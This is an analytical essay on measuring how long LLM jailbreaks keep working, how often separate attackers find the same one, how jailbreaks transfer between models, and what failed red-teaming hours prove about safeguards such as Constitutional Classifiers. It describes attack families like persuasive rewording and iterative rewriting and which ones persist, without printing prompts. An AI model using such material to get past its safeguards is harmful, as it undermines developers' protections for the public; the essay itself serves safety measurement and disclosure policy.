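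0DIN is a bug bounty program that pays researchers for jailbreaks and sells security products based on them. It reruns its catalogue of known jailbreaks whenever a new model comes out. Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, reported that 130 of these jailbreaks worked on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5.

Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 in June 2026 before 0DIN had finished its test, so Hall describes the 11 as a minimum. Anthropic retrained the classifier before access returned in July, so a rerun after that could not have completed the same test.

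The counts in Hall's post don't show what share of jailbreaks kept working from one model to the next, because the post gives neither the size of 0DIN's catalogue nor the overlap between the three lists. Dividing one count by another gives 70% for the move from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 and 12% for the next move, to Fable 5. These percentages are correct only if 0DIN ran the same complete catalogue each time and every jailbreak that worked on the newer model had also worked on the older one.

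If we don't know how many of the same jailbreaks worked on both models, the survival rate from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 could be almost anything up to 70%. Suppose only 50 of the 91 jailbreaks that worked on Opus 4.8 had also worked on Opus 4.7, and the other 41 were recent additions to the catalogue or older prompts that had failed on Opus 4.7. Then 50 of the 130 jailbreaks that worked on Opus 4.7 survived, or 38%. For Fable 5, the results don't set an upper limit. If 0DIN had tried only a fifth of its catalogue when access ended, a complete run might have found around 55 working jailbreaks.

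The catalogue grew from just over 450 tests in July 2025 (Figueroa, 2025, *0DIN’s Real-World Jailbreak Benchmark*) to 1,697 on 0DIN's continuously updated *LLM Security Rankings* page. This growth can distort raw counts of successful jailbreaks. On the same page, the success rate is about 36% for both GPT-5.6 and GPT-5.4, but the newer model has more successful jailbreaks because 0DIN ran more tests on it (617 of 1,697, compared with 492 of 1,385).

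Outsiders can't fill in the missing data on overlap, because 0DIN's *Public Disclosures* page has 92 public entries and nearly 800 hidden ones. 0DIN may well have the data, since it offers customers a feed that lists the affected models for each finding, along with test results scored for reproducibility.

0DIN benefits when customers believe that old jailbreaks keep working, so its results call for some caution. However, the decline it reported reflects well on Anthropic, and Hall credits Anthropic with real progress. Most likely, Fable 5 resisted far more of the catalogue in June than either Opus model had. That comparison is useful, but it doesn't measure how long a jailbreak keeps working.

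### Deaths by chance, and revivals

Even a complete list of which jailbreaks survived would be hard to interpret, because some stop working for reasons unrelated to better safeguards. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) showed this with 150 small models in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. They started from models that other researchers had pretrained on 25 different datasets, with three separate runs for each. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from a large body of text. They gave every model the same safety training, then collected 20 responses from each to more than 3,000 jailbreak prompts.

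Chang and colleagues called a prompt reliable if the model failed to refuse it at least 90% of the time. When they repeated only the later training, with the examples in a different order, 75% of the prompts that were reliable on one model were also reliable on the other. Between models from separate pretraining runs on the same data, 61% were. So about 39% of the reliable prompts would have stopped being reliable when one model replaced another, even though the new model was not designed to be safer.

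The strict threshold exaggerates the turnover. A prompt that works 90% of the time on one model and 85% on the next counts as no longer working, though an attacker would hardly notice the difference. Chang and colleagues took the 10% of prompts that worked best on one model and tried them on a model from another training run on the same data, where the prompts worked only about 7% less often. Publishing the success rates themselves would avoid much of this problem.

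Chance differences between models affect how long a single jailbreak keeps working more than they affect how many work in total. If a new model differs from the old one only by chance, some prompts stop working and others start, and the total should stay about the same if the prompts weren't developed against either model. But a bounty catalogue consists of prompts that researchers developed against models already available. Figueroa wrote that 0DIN paid for a submission if it scored at least 70% on any model in the program, so its count could fall somewhat on a new model that was no safer. Chance might account for part of the drop from 130 to 91, but it is unlikely to explain a drop to 11 if the Fable 5 test was nearly complete. However, Chang and colleagues' models have only a billion parameters, and nobody has published the same experiment on models of commercial size.

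A jailbreak can also fail because the model is too weak to follow it. *JailMeter* (2026) retested 11 existing jailbreak methods on 12 models from OpenAI's GPT and Meta's Llama series. The methods generally succeeded less often on newer models, most clearly within a single series. But success rates were also low on some smaller models, because those models lost track of complicated instructions and gave answers useless to an attacker. A jailbreak that fails for this reason might work on a more capable successor with the same safeguards.

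One technique did appear to start working again when Anthropic replaced Fable 5 with Fable 5.1. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) used automated attacks based on 7,826 harmful requests, and counted an attempt as successful only when at least four of five judge models agreed that the answer was harmful. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded.

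| Type of attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed templates and disguises | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not tested |
| A single persuasive rewording | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Repeated rewriting in response to the model's answers | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |

With a threshold of 1% for counting a technique as working, persuasion worked on Opus 4.8, failed on Fable 5 and worked again on Fable 5.1. A study that stopped retesting techniques once they failed would have missed that persuasion worked again.

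The size of the increase is uncertain because Franco used a newer attacker model against Fable 5.1 than against the other two. But a stronger attacker should have raised success rates in all the tests, and exposure to child-safety requests under repeated rewriting fell by almost half. Fable 5.1 also replied to more of the attacks than Fable 5 did (76% against 56%), which explains much of the gap in the table's last row. It does not explain the gap for persuasion, which was just as wide among attacks that got a reply. Franco claims only that the direction of the change is reliable.

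The low rates for fixed templates fit the earlier results from GPT-3.5, where the well-known human-written prompts stopped working first. Methods that repeatedly rewrite the prompt have lasted longer. Franco used one of these, Tree of Attacks with Pruning, which is also one of the three automated methods whose success rates held steady in Chu and colleagues' retests. In their main experiment it succeeded on 71% of questions put to GPT-4, although questions asked without a jailbreak already succeeded 38% of the time. Franco's rates were between 5% and 9%, but the difference doesn't measure a decline because the two studies used different questions, judges and models. About two years after the earlier study, the technique still counted as working on all three Claude models at a threshold of 1%, but on none of them at 10%.

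A technique can also stop working on one company's model while still working on another's. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, the research organisation FAR.AI reported that Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood its attack toolkit, while Grok 4.5 did not. Some of the jailbreaks that worked in its tests used building blocks from public forums and code repositories. Anyone reporting a technique's lifetime therefore has to say which service it stopped working on.

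### A lifetime that developers could publish

Researchers can measure the lifetime of an exact prompt on a named service. The lifetime could start on the date someone first showed that the prompt worked and end at the first scheduled retest where its success rate was below a stated threshold. The service is a better target than a single model because an attacker will use whatever the developer currently offers. If the developer replaces the model, researchers test the same prompt on its successor and, if the prompt fails, record the replacement as a possible cause.

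A developer can measure how long a family of prompts keeps working only for a fixed amount of effort spent rewording them. At every retest, the developer could use the same program to generate, say, 50 rewordings and report the best result after checking it with fresh attempts to rule out luck. Better rewording programs will appear, so the developer would need to keep using the old one for comparison and report results from a newer one separately. For a whole technique, success rates over time are more informative than the date it stopped working, because one new prompt can always make it work again.

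Readers could check any of these figures only if the developer published a record for each jailbreak in a fixed group. An anonymous number could replace the prompt, so the record would not help an attacker. The record should give the date of discovery and, for every retest, the date, the versions of the model and classifiers, the number of attempts and successes, and the method of judging. Jailbreaks that seem to have stopped working should stay in the group, because otherwise no one will notice if they start working again. Newly found ones should form a new group, so that they don't hide how many of the older ones have stopped working. Readers could then apply the survival methods used for software vulnerabilities, though they should expect jailbreaks to stop working in clusters around updates.

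A developer could also estimate how many jailbreaks stop working by chance. It could repeat the later stages of a model's training with the examples in a different order, as Chang and colleagues did, and run the group of jailbreaks on both copies. If 25% of them failed on the second copy, a 25% failure rate at the next release would be poor evidence that the safeguards had improved. Repeating these stages would be expensive for a large model, but much cheaper than repeating pretraining.

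These records would still cover only the jailbreaks that the developer knows about, which it will usually try to block. Jailbreaks that attackers keep to themselves may last much longer. RAND could estimate how long secret software exploits last because one group of exploit builders opened its records to outsiders. The nearest equivalent for jailbreaks is a private catalogue like 0DIN's, whose owner could publish dates and overlaps without revealing the prompts.

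## How often separate attackers find the same flaw

When a developer blocks a jailbreak that a researcher reported, this hinders other attackers only if they had found the same jailbreak or would have found it later. Likewise, if separate searchers hardly ever find the same software vulnerability, a software maker can fix hundreds of reported flaws without fixing any that criminals hold.

Rediscovery, or collision, is the independent discovery of a flaw that someone else has already found. In 2014, a Google engineer and the Finnish security company Codenomicon found Heartbleed, a serious flaw in OpenSSL, within days of each other, although it had been in the code for years. Memorable coincidences like this don't show how common rediscovery is.

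### Four estimates from software

In arguing against searching for flaws, Rescorla assumed that rediscovery was rare enough to ignore. *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* (Ozment, 2005) tested this assumption on three years of Microsoft's security bulletins, which often credit the people who reported a flaw. When a bulletin named several people, Ozment checked their published reports or wrote to them to find out whether they had worked separately. Of the 182 flaws with a credited finder, 14 had two or three independent finders.

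*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) used records from Chrome, Firefox, Android and OpenSSL to calculate what share of flaws, mainly the most severe ones, at least two separate parties had reported. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues, 2023) made a similar count for Firefox and Chromium, with more data and flaws of every severity. RAND's study by Ablon and Bogart instead measured how much of one group's secret stock of flaws outsiders found and made public.

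| Study | Flaws | When a second discovery counts | Share found again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ozment | 182 in Microsoft products, 2002–2004 | Before Microsoft released a fix | 7.7% |
| Herr and colleagues | 2,679 in four products, 2009–2017 | Before the fix became public | 12.7% |
| Atefi and colleagues | Those in stable (widely used) releases of Chromium and Firefox, up to 2022 | When a different person files a duplicate report | 8.6% (Chromium), 9.3% (Firefox) |
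| Ablon and Bogart | One group's private exploits, 2002–2016 | When the flaw becomes public within a one-year interval | 5.76% |

The 12.7% figure combines very different products. The rate was 21.9% for Android, 14.0% for Firefox, 10.8% for Chrome and 3.5% for OpenSSL. The OpenSSL rate is based on only two duplicates among 57 flaws. The project's records evidently miss some duplicates, since they list a single finder even for Heartbleed. For the 287 severe Android flaws recorded in 2016, a rate of 6% would mean that other people also found about 17 of them, while a rate of 21.9% would mean about 63.

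### Why the estimates differ

Once a maker has fixed a flaw, hardly anyone reports it again, so the bulletins and bug trackers record rediscoveries only between the first report and the fix. A maker that takes longer to fix its flaws will receive more duplicate reports, and its rediscovery rate will look higher even if its flaws are no easier to find.

Rediscovery rates can mislead unless they are read alongside how many people were searching and for how long. In Chromium, people rediscovered 8.6% of the flaws in stable releases but only 4.3% of those in development releases, which mostly testers use. Yet Atefi and colleagues conclude that the flaws in development releases are easier to find. The rate for stable releases was only twice as high, even though they had more than six times as many outside reporters (1,297 compared with 198) and their flaws stayed open nearly seven times as long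 (an average of 81 days compared with 12).

RAND's figures involve a different delay, because RAND counted an outsider's discovery only when the flaw became public. By then the outsider had usually reported it and the maker had prepared a fix. If that takes about 81 days, as it did on average for stable Chromium, very few discoveries can be counted within 90 days. This helps explain why RAND's 90-day rate is 0.87%, while Herr and colleagues' three-month rates are 9.5% for Chrome and 20.2% for Android, a difference they call striking.

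The flaws in bug trackers also differ from those in RAND's data. A bug tracker contains flaws that somebody found and chose to report, in products that hundreds of people search. BUSBY, the group behind RAND's data, chose flaws for their usefulness in attacks. Ablon and Bogart suggest that private groups and public bug hunters look for different flaws and use different techniques. Fuzzers, for example, often find different flaws than people reading code do. Rediscovery rates also vary with severity. Bugcrowd, a company that runs bug bounties, told Herr and colleagues that researchers rediscovered 16.9% of the most severe flaws in its data, but 28.1% and 25.8% of those in the next two tiers.

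RAND's 5.76% also depends on an unusual calculation. Ablon and Bogart divided the 14 years into one-year intervals, calculated the share of the stock that outsiders had disclosed by the end of each, removed the disclosed exploits, and took the median of the yearly shares. The shares varied widely, with a standard deviation of 6.79 percentage points. If discoveries come in bursts, the median can be low even when outsiders find many exploits. With 30-day intervals, the median was zero, although outsiders did find some of the exploits.

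RAND's survival analysis of the same records implies a much higher rate. If exploits last 6.9 years on average and the hazard rate is constant, outsiders should disclose 1 − e^(−1/6.9), or about 13.5%, of the surviving exploits each year. Part of the difference is probably because the collision calculation included in its total exploits of unknown status and those that code rewrites had removed, while the survival analysis left both out. The 5.76% figure is therefore probably too low as an estimate of the yearly risk of disclosure for a secret exploit that still works.

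BASIC, a security think tank, also judged the 5.7% too low, partly because it leaves out third parties working on the same platforms. Clary (2017), in *Adding Data to the VEP Debate*, points out that critics of government stockpiling mainly fear that a foreign agency will find the same flaw and keep it secret, whereas RAND measured how often flaws became public. Clary thinks RAND's figure could overstate the risk from foreign agencies, which may search in quite different places. Nobody outside the agencies can check this, and the only available sample of an agency's stock is tiny. Herr and colleagues note that somebody else had already found one of five serious vulnerabilities in a leak of tools from the US National Security Agency (NSA).

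### What changed in the revised Herr paper

The 12.7% figure comes from a version published in October 2017. In July, Herr and colleagues had reported that two or more people separately found 15% to 20% of a set of more than 4,300 flaws within a year. For Chrome, they had used the "duplicate" labels in Chromium's bug tracker. Later that month, Herr and Schneier (2017), in *What You See Is What You Get*, acknowledged that this was a mistake, because many of the duplicates came from ClusterFuzz, Google's automated fuzzing system, or from one person reporting the same flaw several times.

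For the revision, Herr and colleagues checked the labelled duplicates by hand, kept only flaws in Chrome's stable releases and required reports from two different parties. Chrome's rate rose from 6% to 9% in their first pass to 10.8% in the final version, while Firefox's fell from 17.1% to 14%. They found no errors in the Android data, which gave the highest of the four rates, but this data is the hardest for outsiders to check because a Google employee extracted it partly from an internal database.

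Herr and Schneier also withdrew a claim about the NSA. In the July abstract, they had combined their rediscovery rates with an outside estimate of how many undisclosed flaws the agency held, and suggested that rediscovery of the US government's secret flaws might account for up to a third of all zero-days detected in use each year. They conceded that this was at best a thought experiment, since no public source describes what the agency holds.

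Even after the revision, a flaw counts as rediscovered if ClusterFuzz and an outsider both found it, so the Chrome rate may largely reflect how often fuzzers hit the same crash. Herr and colleagues reply to this objection that attackers can run fuzzers too. That is a good answer for flaws that fuzzers can find, but it gives no reason to expect a 10.8% rate for a subtle flaw that somebody found by reading the code for a month.

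### How soon the second discovery comes

In both Chrome and Android, more than 60% of the rediscoveries came within a month of the first report. People had rediscovered 6.9% of Chrome's flaws after a month and 10.2% after a year. For Android the figures were 13.9% and 21.9%.

Some of this clustering is artificial, because duplicate reports stop once a flaw is fixed. Atefi and colleagues corrected for this by calculating, for each day after the first report, the share of still-unfixed flaws that somebody rediscovered that day. The share still fell steeply, whereas a constant hazard rate would have kept it level. Their fitted curve for Chromium is proportional to *t*^(−0.7), where *t* is the number of days since the first report, so the chance of rediscovery on day 30 is about 9% of the chance on day 1.

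This can happen even if no individual flaw becomes harder to find. If some flaws are easy to find and others hard, people soon rediscover the easy ones, and the flaws that remain are mostly hard. Searchers may also respond to the same events. Ozment lists events such as the release of new tools, the discovery of a new class of flaw and sudden interest in a neglected part of a system. For example, researchers published 22 vulnerabilities in graphics libraries between August and October 2004. If the same news leads two people to start looking at image files in the same month, their discoveries are hardly a coincidence, even though they work separately.

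### Estimating the flaws that nobody has found

The overlap between searchers' findings can also help estimate how many flaws remain. The method, capture-recapture, comes from biology. *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models* describes how researchers catch, mark and release some animals, then catch a second sample and count the marked ones. Microsoft's *Estimating Hidden Bug Count* applies the idea to two independent searches for security bugs.

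Suppose team A finds 20 flaws in a program and team B, working separately, finds 15. Six are the same. Team B has found 6 of A's 20 flaws, or 30%. If B is equally likely to find any flaw in the program, its 15 flaws should be about 30% of the total, which gives 15 / 0.3 = 50. The general formula is

estimated total = (A's flaws × B's flaws) / flaws in common = 20 × 15 / 6 = 50.

Together the teams have found 20 + 15 − 6 = 29 different flaws, so about 21 remain undiscovered. The estimated total of about 50 is sensitive to the overlap, and would be 75 if the teams had four flaws in common or about 38 if they had eight.

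The assumption that all flaws are equally easy to find is a bigger problem. Suppose the program contains 10 easy flaws and 240 hard ones.

| Type of flaw | Real number | A finds | B finds | Expected in common |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 10 | 8 | 7 | 5.6 |
| Hard | 240 | 12 | 8 | 0.4 |
| All | 250 | 20 | 15 | 6 |

B finds 70% of the easy flaws and one in 30 of the hard ones, so it should find 5.6 of A's eight easy flaws and 0.4 of its twelve hard ones, for a total of six. The teams report the same counts as before, and the formula again gives 50, but the program contains 250 flaws and neither team has found 221 of them. Nearly all of the overlap came from the easy flaws, which made the search look far more thorough than it was. Since people rediscover some types of flaw much more often than others, real estimates are likely to be too low for the same reason.

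The opposite error, an estimate that is too high, occurs when teams specialise. If A examines mainly the graphics code and B mainly the networking code, they will find few of the same flaws even if few remain. Atefi and colleagues found that Google's and Mozilla's own staff reported different types of flaw from outside bug hunters. According to *A Comparison and Integration of Capture-Recapture Models*, these methods are known for extreme overestimates and underestimates.

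The overlap is useful even without an estimate of the total number of flaws. If the maker repairs all 20 of A's flaws, B loses six of its 15, or 40%, whether the program contains 50 flaws or 250. B still has the other nine and may need only one of them for an attack.

### When two jailbreaks are the same

Measuring how often separate teams find the same jailbreak requires a rule for when two jailbreaks count as the same. In software, two reports usually describe the same flaw if one code change fixes both. Most jailbreaks have no such fix, so whether two count as the same depends almost entirely on how broadly the researcher defines each one.

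Suppose two red teams attack the same model, and A submits 20 working prompts and B submits 15. No two prompts have identical wording, so the formula divides by zero and gives no estimate. Someone then groups the prompts by technique and judges that A used six techniques and B five, with four in common. The estimated total is now 6 × 5 / 4, or 7.5 techniques. The estimate for the same model therefore depends on how the prompts are grouped, and so do counts from real collections. Shen and colleagues, for example, would have counted more or fewer than 131 families of prompts with a different similarity threshold.

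The total number of exact prompts that work would be meaningless even if someone could calculate it. A program contains a finite amount of code, but people can reword, translate, lengthen or combine prompts in practically unlimited ways. A developer that blocked a million working prompts would not know whether it had blocked most of them or almost none. There are fewer techniques than prompts, but people keep inventing and combining them. Basic capture-recapture assumes that the population does not change between the two samples. New techniques violate that assumption, and so does retraining classifiers between two red-teaming exercises.

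To measure how much two teams' findings overlap, a developer could update its safeguards using only team A's jailbreaks and then test them against team B's. If the update blocks 12 of B's 15 jailbreaks, the teams were mostly exploiting the same weaknesses, however different their prompts look. If it blocks only two, a third team will probably find something new. The developer would also need to check that the update hadn't simply made the classifiers stricter about everything, for instance by comparing how many harmless requests they block before and after.

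If two teams both report no universal jailbreak, they have no findings to compare. Their failure could mean that none exists or that both teams lacked the skill to find one. Skill can matter more than hours, as the UK AI Security Institute's quick progress against Fable 5 suggests. Narrower jailbreaks are more common, so they would be better to compare.

Jailbreakers also borrow from each other, as FAR.AI's tests showed. If two teams start from the same forum post, they will find many of the same flaws, and capture-recapture will underestimate how many remain. Software research has the same problem to a lesser degree, because bug hunters follow each other's work and move to whatever product has just been shown to be weak. But for a developer deciding what to fix first, it hardly matters whether the next attacker invents a technique or reads about it.

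### One jailbreak on many models

A vulnerability in Firefox usually does not affect Chrome, because different programmers wrote most of the code. A jailbreak found on one model is more likely to work on another, which is called transfer. Transfer has much the same effect as rediscovery, because a developer can face a jailbreak from someone who may never have tried to break that developer's model.

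In the cleanest measurements, Chang and colleagues found that 61% to 75% of the reliable prompts for one small model were also reliable on another trained in almost the same way. These rates are much higher than the 12.7% for software, but they measure something different. The software rate is the chance that a second person finds and reports a flaw that is known to exist, while the transfer rate is the chance that a known jailbreak also works on another model, which requires no second search.

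Transfer increases the number of people who are in effect searching a given model for jailbreaks. Suppose 100 people each find one jailbreak for a developer's model, and 900 people each find one for its competitors' models. If 40% of those 900 transfer, the developer faces 460 working jailbreaks, 360 of them from people its bug bounty never reached. The developer's account monitoring would not have detected those people either, because they were searching other models, possibly a downloaded one that nobody monitors.

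There are good reasons to expect attacks to transfer between commercial models. Developers pretrain on much of the same public text and teach refusal in similar ways, sometimes with examples that another model wrote, so their models may share blind spots. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) attributes transfer to similarities in how models represent text internally. By contrast, two programmers who write browsers separately will make the same kinds of mistake but rarely in the same place.

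Automated attacks could increase the overlap, because attackers who use the same program, or ask the same AI model to write their prompts, will tend to try the same ideas, much as people who run the same fuzzer hit the same crashes. Franco's repeated-rewriting attack, for example, had some success on each of three Claude models, so anyone who ran it for long enough would have found a prompt that worked on each.

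It is much less clear how far Chang and colleagues' rates apply to different companies' models. Their models shared their safety training, so jailbreaks should transfer between them unusually often. A jailbreak for a commercial service must also get past safety classifiers, which each company builds separately. FAR.AI's mixed results across companies confirm that a jailbreak that works on one service may fail on another. Most plausibly, transfer is common between models with similar training and only light safeguards, and separate classifiers make it considerably rarer. To test this, developers would have to exchange jailbreaks and publish the share that work on each other's services.

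### Whether withholding a jailbreak protects anyone

Someone who finds a jailbreak can report it privately to the developer, publish it, or keep it secret. One argument for keeping a software flaw secret, even from its maker, is that a patch can reveal the flaw to attackers before everyone has installed it. A hosted model largely avoids this problem, because a fix reaches all users at once and an attacker sees only that certain prompts no longer work.

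Reporting jailbreaks privately to the developer therefore has little downside for the public. The benefit may be small if other attackers hold different jailbreaks. Ablon and Bogart consider the same argument for stockpiling software vulnerabilities: if another vulnerability usually exists, disclosing one protects people only modestly. But even a modest benefit favors reporting, and keeping jailbreaks from the developer is risky. Clary points out that hacking tools can leak or be stolen, as happened to both the NSA and the CIA, and low rediscovery rates don't prevent that. A private catalogue of working jailbreaks would be a similarly attractive target. The main legitimate reason to withhold some is to test whether the developer's next fix works on jailbreaks it hasn't seen, and that requires only a short delay.

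According to Rescorla's inequality, if a flaw does four times as much damage after publication as it does while few attackers know of it, publishing it reduces the expected damage only when the chance of rediscovery exceeds 80%. Ozment found a rediscovery rate of 7.7%, which is not negligible but is far below 80%. That rate covers only the months before a fix, so the chance over a flaw's whole life must be higher.

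If a developer blocks a jailbreak before anyone publishes it, so that publication does only a quarter as much damage as secret use by a few attackers, the threshold drops to 0.25 / 1.25, or 20%. Android's rediscovery rate would just exceed that. But the fix also has to block reworded versions. If rewording can still make the jailbreak work, as it did for many prompts on GPT-3.5, attackers can use the published version as a good starting point.

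Publishing an attack is riskier when it transfers between models, because one developer's fix doesn't protect the others' models. Some software flaws likewise affect several makers' products. Ozment describes a model by Hasan Cavusoglu and colleagues in which no disclosure policy can guarantee that every maker will release a patch for such a flaw. A sensible finder would tell all the affected developers privately and set a deadline before publishing. CERT/CC, an organisation that coordinates software disclosures, allowed makers 45 days in 2005. A shorter deadline would be reasonable for hosted models, because more than 60% of rediscoveries in Chrome and Android came within a month and hosted models need no patch on users' machines.

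Disclosure deadlines don't help once a model's weights have been released, but publishing a jailbreak for such a model gives attackers little, since they can already remove its refusal training. The greater danger is that the same jailbreak might also work on a more capable hosted model.

Withholding a jailbreak's details from the public protects people only while other attackers don't have it. This protection could last a long time for an original technique that took an expert weeks to develop, and almost no time for a new combination of tricks from a public forum. Researchers have not measured rediscovery rates for jailbreaks as they have for browser flaws, so a finder has to guess which case applies. Bug bounty programs already receive duplicate submissions, and could supply the missing evidence by publishing how many there are and how many days separate them from the originals, without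 revealing any prompts.

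## What hours of failed attacks can show

Before release, a developer can pay a few hundred people to attack its model and treat their attempts as a sample of later attacks. If every attempt fails, the developer can use the hours spent to calculate an upper limit on how easy the safeguards are to break, assuming that attackers find universal jailbreaks at a constant average rate. That assumption is wrong in several ways, but the calculation is simple and shows how little the failed attacks rule out even when the assumption holds.

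### The limit that zero successes sets

Suppose attackers find λ universal jailbreaks per hour on average. If the discoveries come at random, the chance of finding none in *T* hours is e^(−λ*T*), which is high when λ is small and close to zero when λ is large. By convention, statisticians rule out any rate that would have produced a clean result less than 5% of the time. The highest rate left is the one for which

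e^(−λ*T*) = 0.05, so λ = −ln(0.05) / *T* ≈ 3 / *T*.

For 3,000 hours, the limit is 3/3,000, or one universal jailbreak per 1,000 hours. The test gives fairly strong evidence against higher rates and hardly any against lower ones. If attackers found one every 4,300 hours on average, the safeguards would still pass a 3,000-hour test half the time. For the thousand hours that Anthropic reported for Fable 5, the limit is three per 1,000 hours.

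The 95% refers to how often the method works and does not mean the true rate has a 95% chance of being below the limit. To calculate that probability, a reader would also need an estimate, made before the test, of how breakable such systems usually are. That estimate should probably be pessimistic, because the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has broken every system it has tested.

### Two tests of Constitutional Classifiers

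The best-documented clean result comes from a test of the prototype of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. Anthropic invited 405 people, most of them with some experience of jailbreaking. Of these, 183 counted as active because they sent at least 15 queries and the classifiers blocked at least three of those queries. Participants had two months to find one jailbreak that drew answers to all ten forbidden questions, and none succeeded. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give.

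The participants submitted 113 reports, and none passed on all ten questions. Nine reports passed on more than six. When Anthropic required as much detail as the unguarded model gave, no report passed on more than five.

Nobody timed the participants, so Anthropic estimated their hours from usage logs. It divided the logs into short, equal intervals and counted an interval as worked if the person sent a query in it. It chose the interval length using a survey in which 69 participants reported their own hours. The estimate was 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. The published figure of "over 3,000" is therefore the low end of the range, which is sensible because Anthropic warned that people may have overstated their hours. Using the central estimate would lower the limit from 1 to 0.64 per 1,000 hours.

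The count of zero successes excludes one report that at first appeared to contain a universal jailbreak. Anthropic found that a software error had let participants receive up to 128 more tokens (short pieces of text) after the classifier had flagged an answer, and didn't count the report because the classifier had worked. That is reasonable in a study of classifiers, but an attacker wouldn't care which part of the system had failed. Counting the report as one success raises the 95% limit to about 4.7/*T*, which for 3,000 hours is 1.6 per 1,000 hours.

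Many of the failed attempts would have failed against a model with no safeguards. When Anthropic tried a random tenth of the participants' prompts on a model without safety training, only about 16% succeeded, probably because people had disguised their questions so heavily that the answers were no longer much use. Refusal training reduced the rate to 14%, and adding both classifiers reduced it to 0.5%. The classifiers stopped about 96% of the attempts that would have got past refusal training alone. This comparison is more direct evidence that the classifiers work than the number of hours is, because it separates the failures they caused from those that would have happened anyway.

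In February 2025, Anthropic opened a revised system to the public for a week. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chat interactions, and four of them got through all eight questions. Anthropic judged that one of the four had a universal jailbreak. It considered another's jailbreak borderline because the participant had to change it considerably for some questions and supply part of one answer.

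One universal jailbreak in 3,700 hours is a rate of 0.27 per 1,000 hours, or 0.54 with the borderline case. Both rates are below the upper limit of 1 per 1,000 hours from the prototype test, so the two results are consistent. If attackers had been finding universal jailbreaks in the prototype at a rate of 0.27 per 1,000 hours, they would have found none in 3,000 hours about 44% of the time. The first result therefore did not show that nobody could find a universal jailbreak, and anyone who had calculated the limit would not have been surprised by the second.

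The agreement between the two tests is weak evidence for the method, though. At a rate of one universal jailbreak per 1,000 hours, the public test should have produced 3.7 on average, and only about eight or more would have convincingly contradicted the limit.

The tests also measured different things. The prototype refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic, far too much for a real product, while the classifiers in Anthropic's revised version added only 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate. The bounty's questions covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, while the public test's covered only chemical weapons. Participants in the public test could check their answers with an automatic grader, but for most of the bounty, its participants got feedback only on a first submission and one retry. Public test participants also spent less time each, about 11 hours on average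 compared with 26 for the bounty.

The total of 339 people may leave out those who tried but passed no questions, because Anthropic's chart shows 339 people passing the first question. If the count of hours leaves them out too, the real rate per hour was lower than 0.27.

### From a test to a deployment

Suppose people spend 100,000 hours attacking a model after its release. This is plausible, since the public test attracted 3,700 hours in one week and would have reached 100,000 in about six months at that pace. At the discovery rate from the public test, attackers would discover a universal jailbreak 27 times. At the upper limit on the rate from the prototype test, they would do so 100 times.

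For a developer that wants to prevent every universal jailbreak, the first discovery matters most. If the 100,000 hours are spread evenly over a year, attackers spend about 274 hours a day, and at the public test's rate they would find the first universal jailbreak after two weeks on average. Even if attackers needed an average of 100,000 hours per discovery, they would have a 63% chance of finding at least one during the year.

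A developer would need 300,000 hours of testing without a success to bring the upper limit down to one discovery in 100,000 hours. That is about 150 people attacking the system full time for a year while the developer leaves it unchanged, which no developer is going to do. Hours of failed attacks therefore can't support a claim that nobody will find a universal jailbreak after release, and a developer should plan on somebody finding one.

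The 27 discoveries would leave fewer than 27 different jailbreaks open at once, because separate attackers will sometimes find the same one and the developer will block some before the next appears. Anthropic left its classifiers unchanged all week in its public test, but noted that in a real deployment it could update them and investigate users who kept triggering them. These measures affect how long each jailbreak is useful more than how soon somebody finds the first.

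### Counting lesser breaks

In January 2026, Anthropic published results for a newer system, Constitutional Classifiers++. It estimated that participants had spent 1,736 hours on the final version, built for production, without finding a universal jailbreak. This result gives an upper limit of 1.7 universal jailbreaks per 1,000 hours. The public test of the older system gives a lower limit, 1.3, even though someone found a universal jailbreak, because that test had more than twice as many hours. If the new system were as easy to break as the old one, at 0.27 universal jailbreaks per 1,000 hours, there would still be a 63% chance of finding none in 1,736 hours. The absence of a universal jailbreak is therefore little evidence that the new system is better.

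To compare systems, Anthropic needed to count something that happens more often. It defined a high-risk vulnerability as an attack that gets passing answers to more than five of eight target questions. As before, an answer passes if it has at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answer. Anthropic reported the vulnerability discovery rate, which is the number of these attacks per thousand red-teaming queries, for four designs. The ranges in the last column of the table are 95% confidence intervals calculated from Anthropic's counts.

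| Design | Queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Rate per thousand queries | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 0.010–0.032 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 0.001–0.032 |
| Two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 0.003–0.021 |
| Production version, with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.0001–0.028 |

The rates fall from one design to the next, as Anthropic hoped, but the ranges overlap a great deal. At the oldest design's rate, 198,000 queries should have turned up 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities, and chance alone would produce one or none about 12% of the time. Anthropic's statement that judging the whole exchange together cut successful attempts by more than half depends on two vulnerabilities, and chance alone would produce two or fewer about 21% of the time. The newer designs are probably harder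 to break, because there are good technical reasons to expect it and the results all point the same way, but the size of the improvement is almost unknown.

For the two later designs, Anthropic also replaced four of the eight test questions and gave participants the old ones, with their marking schemes, to practise on, which should have helped the attackers. It raised the reward for universal jailbreaks and lowered it for attacks that got answers to fewer questions, which may have discouraged people from submitting an attack that worked on only six. These changes could have biased the comparison in either direction.

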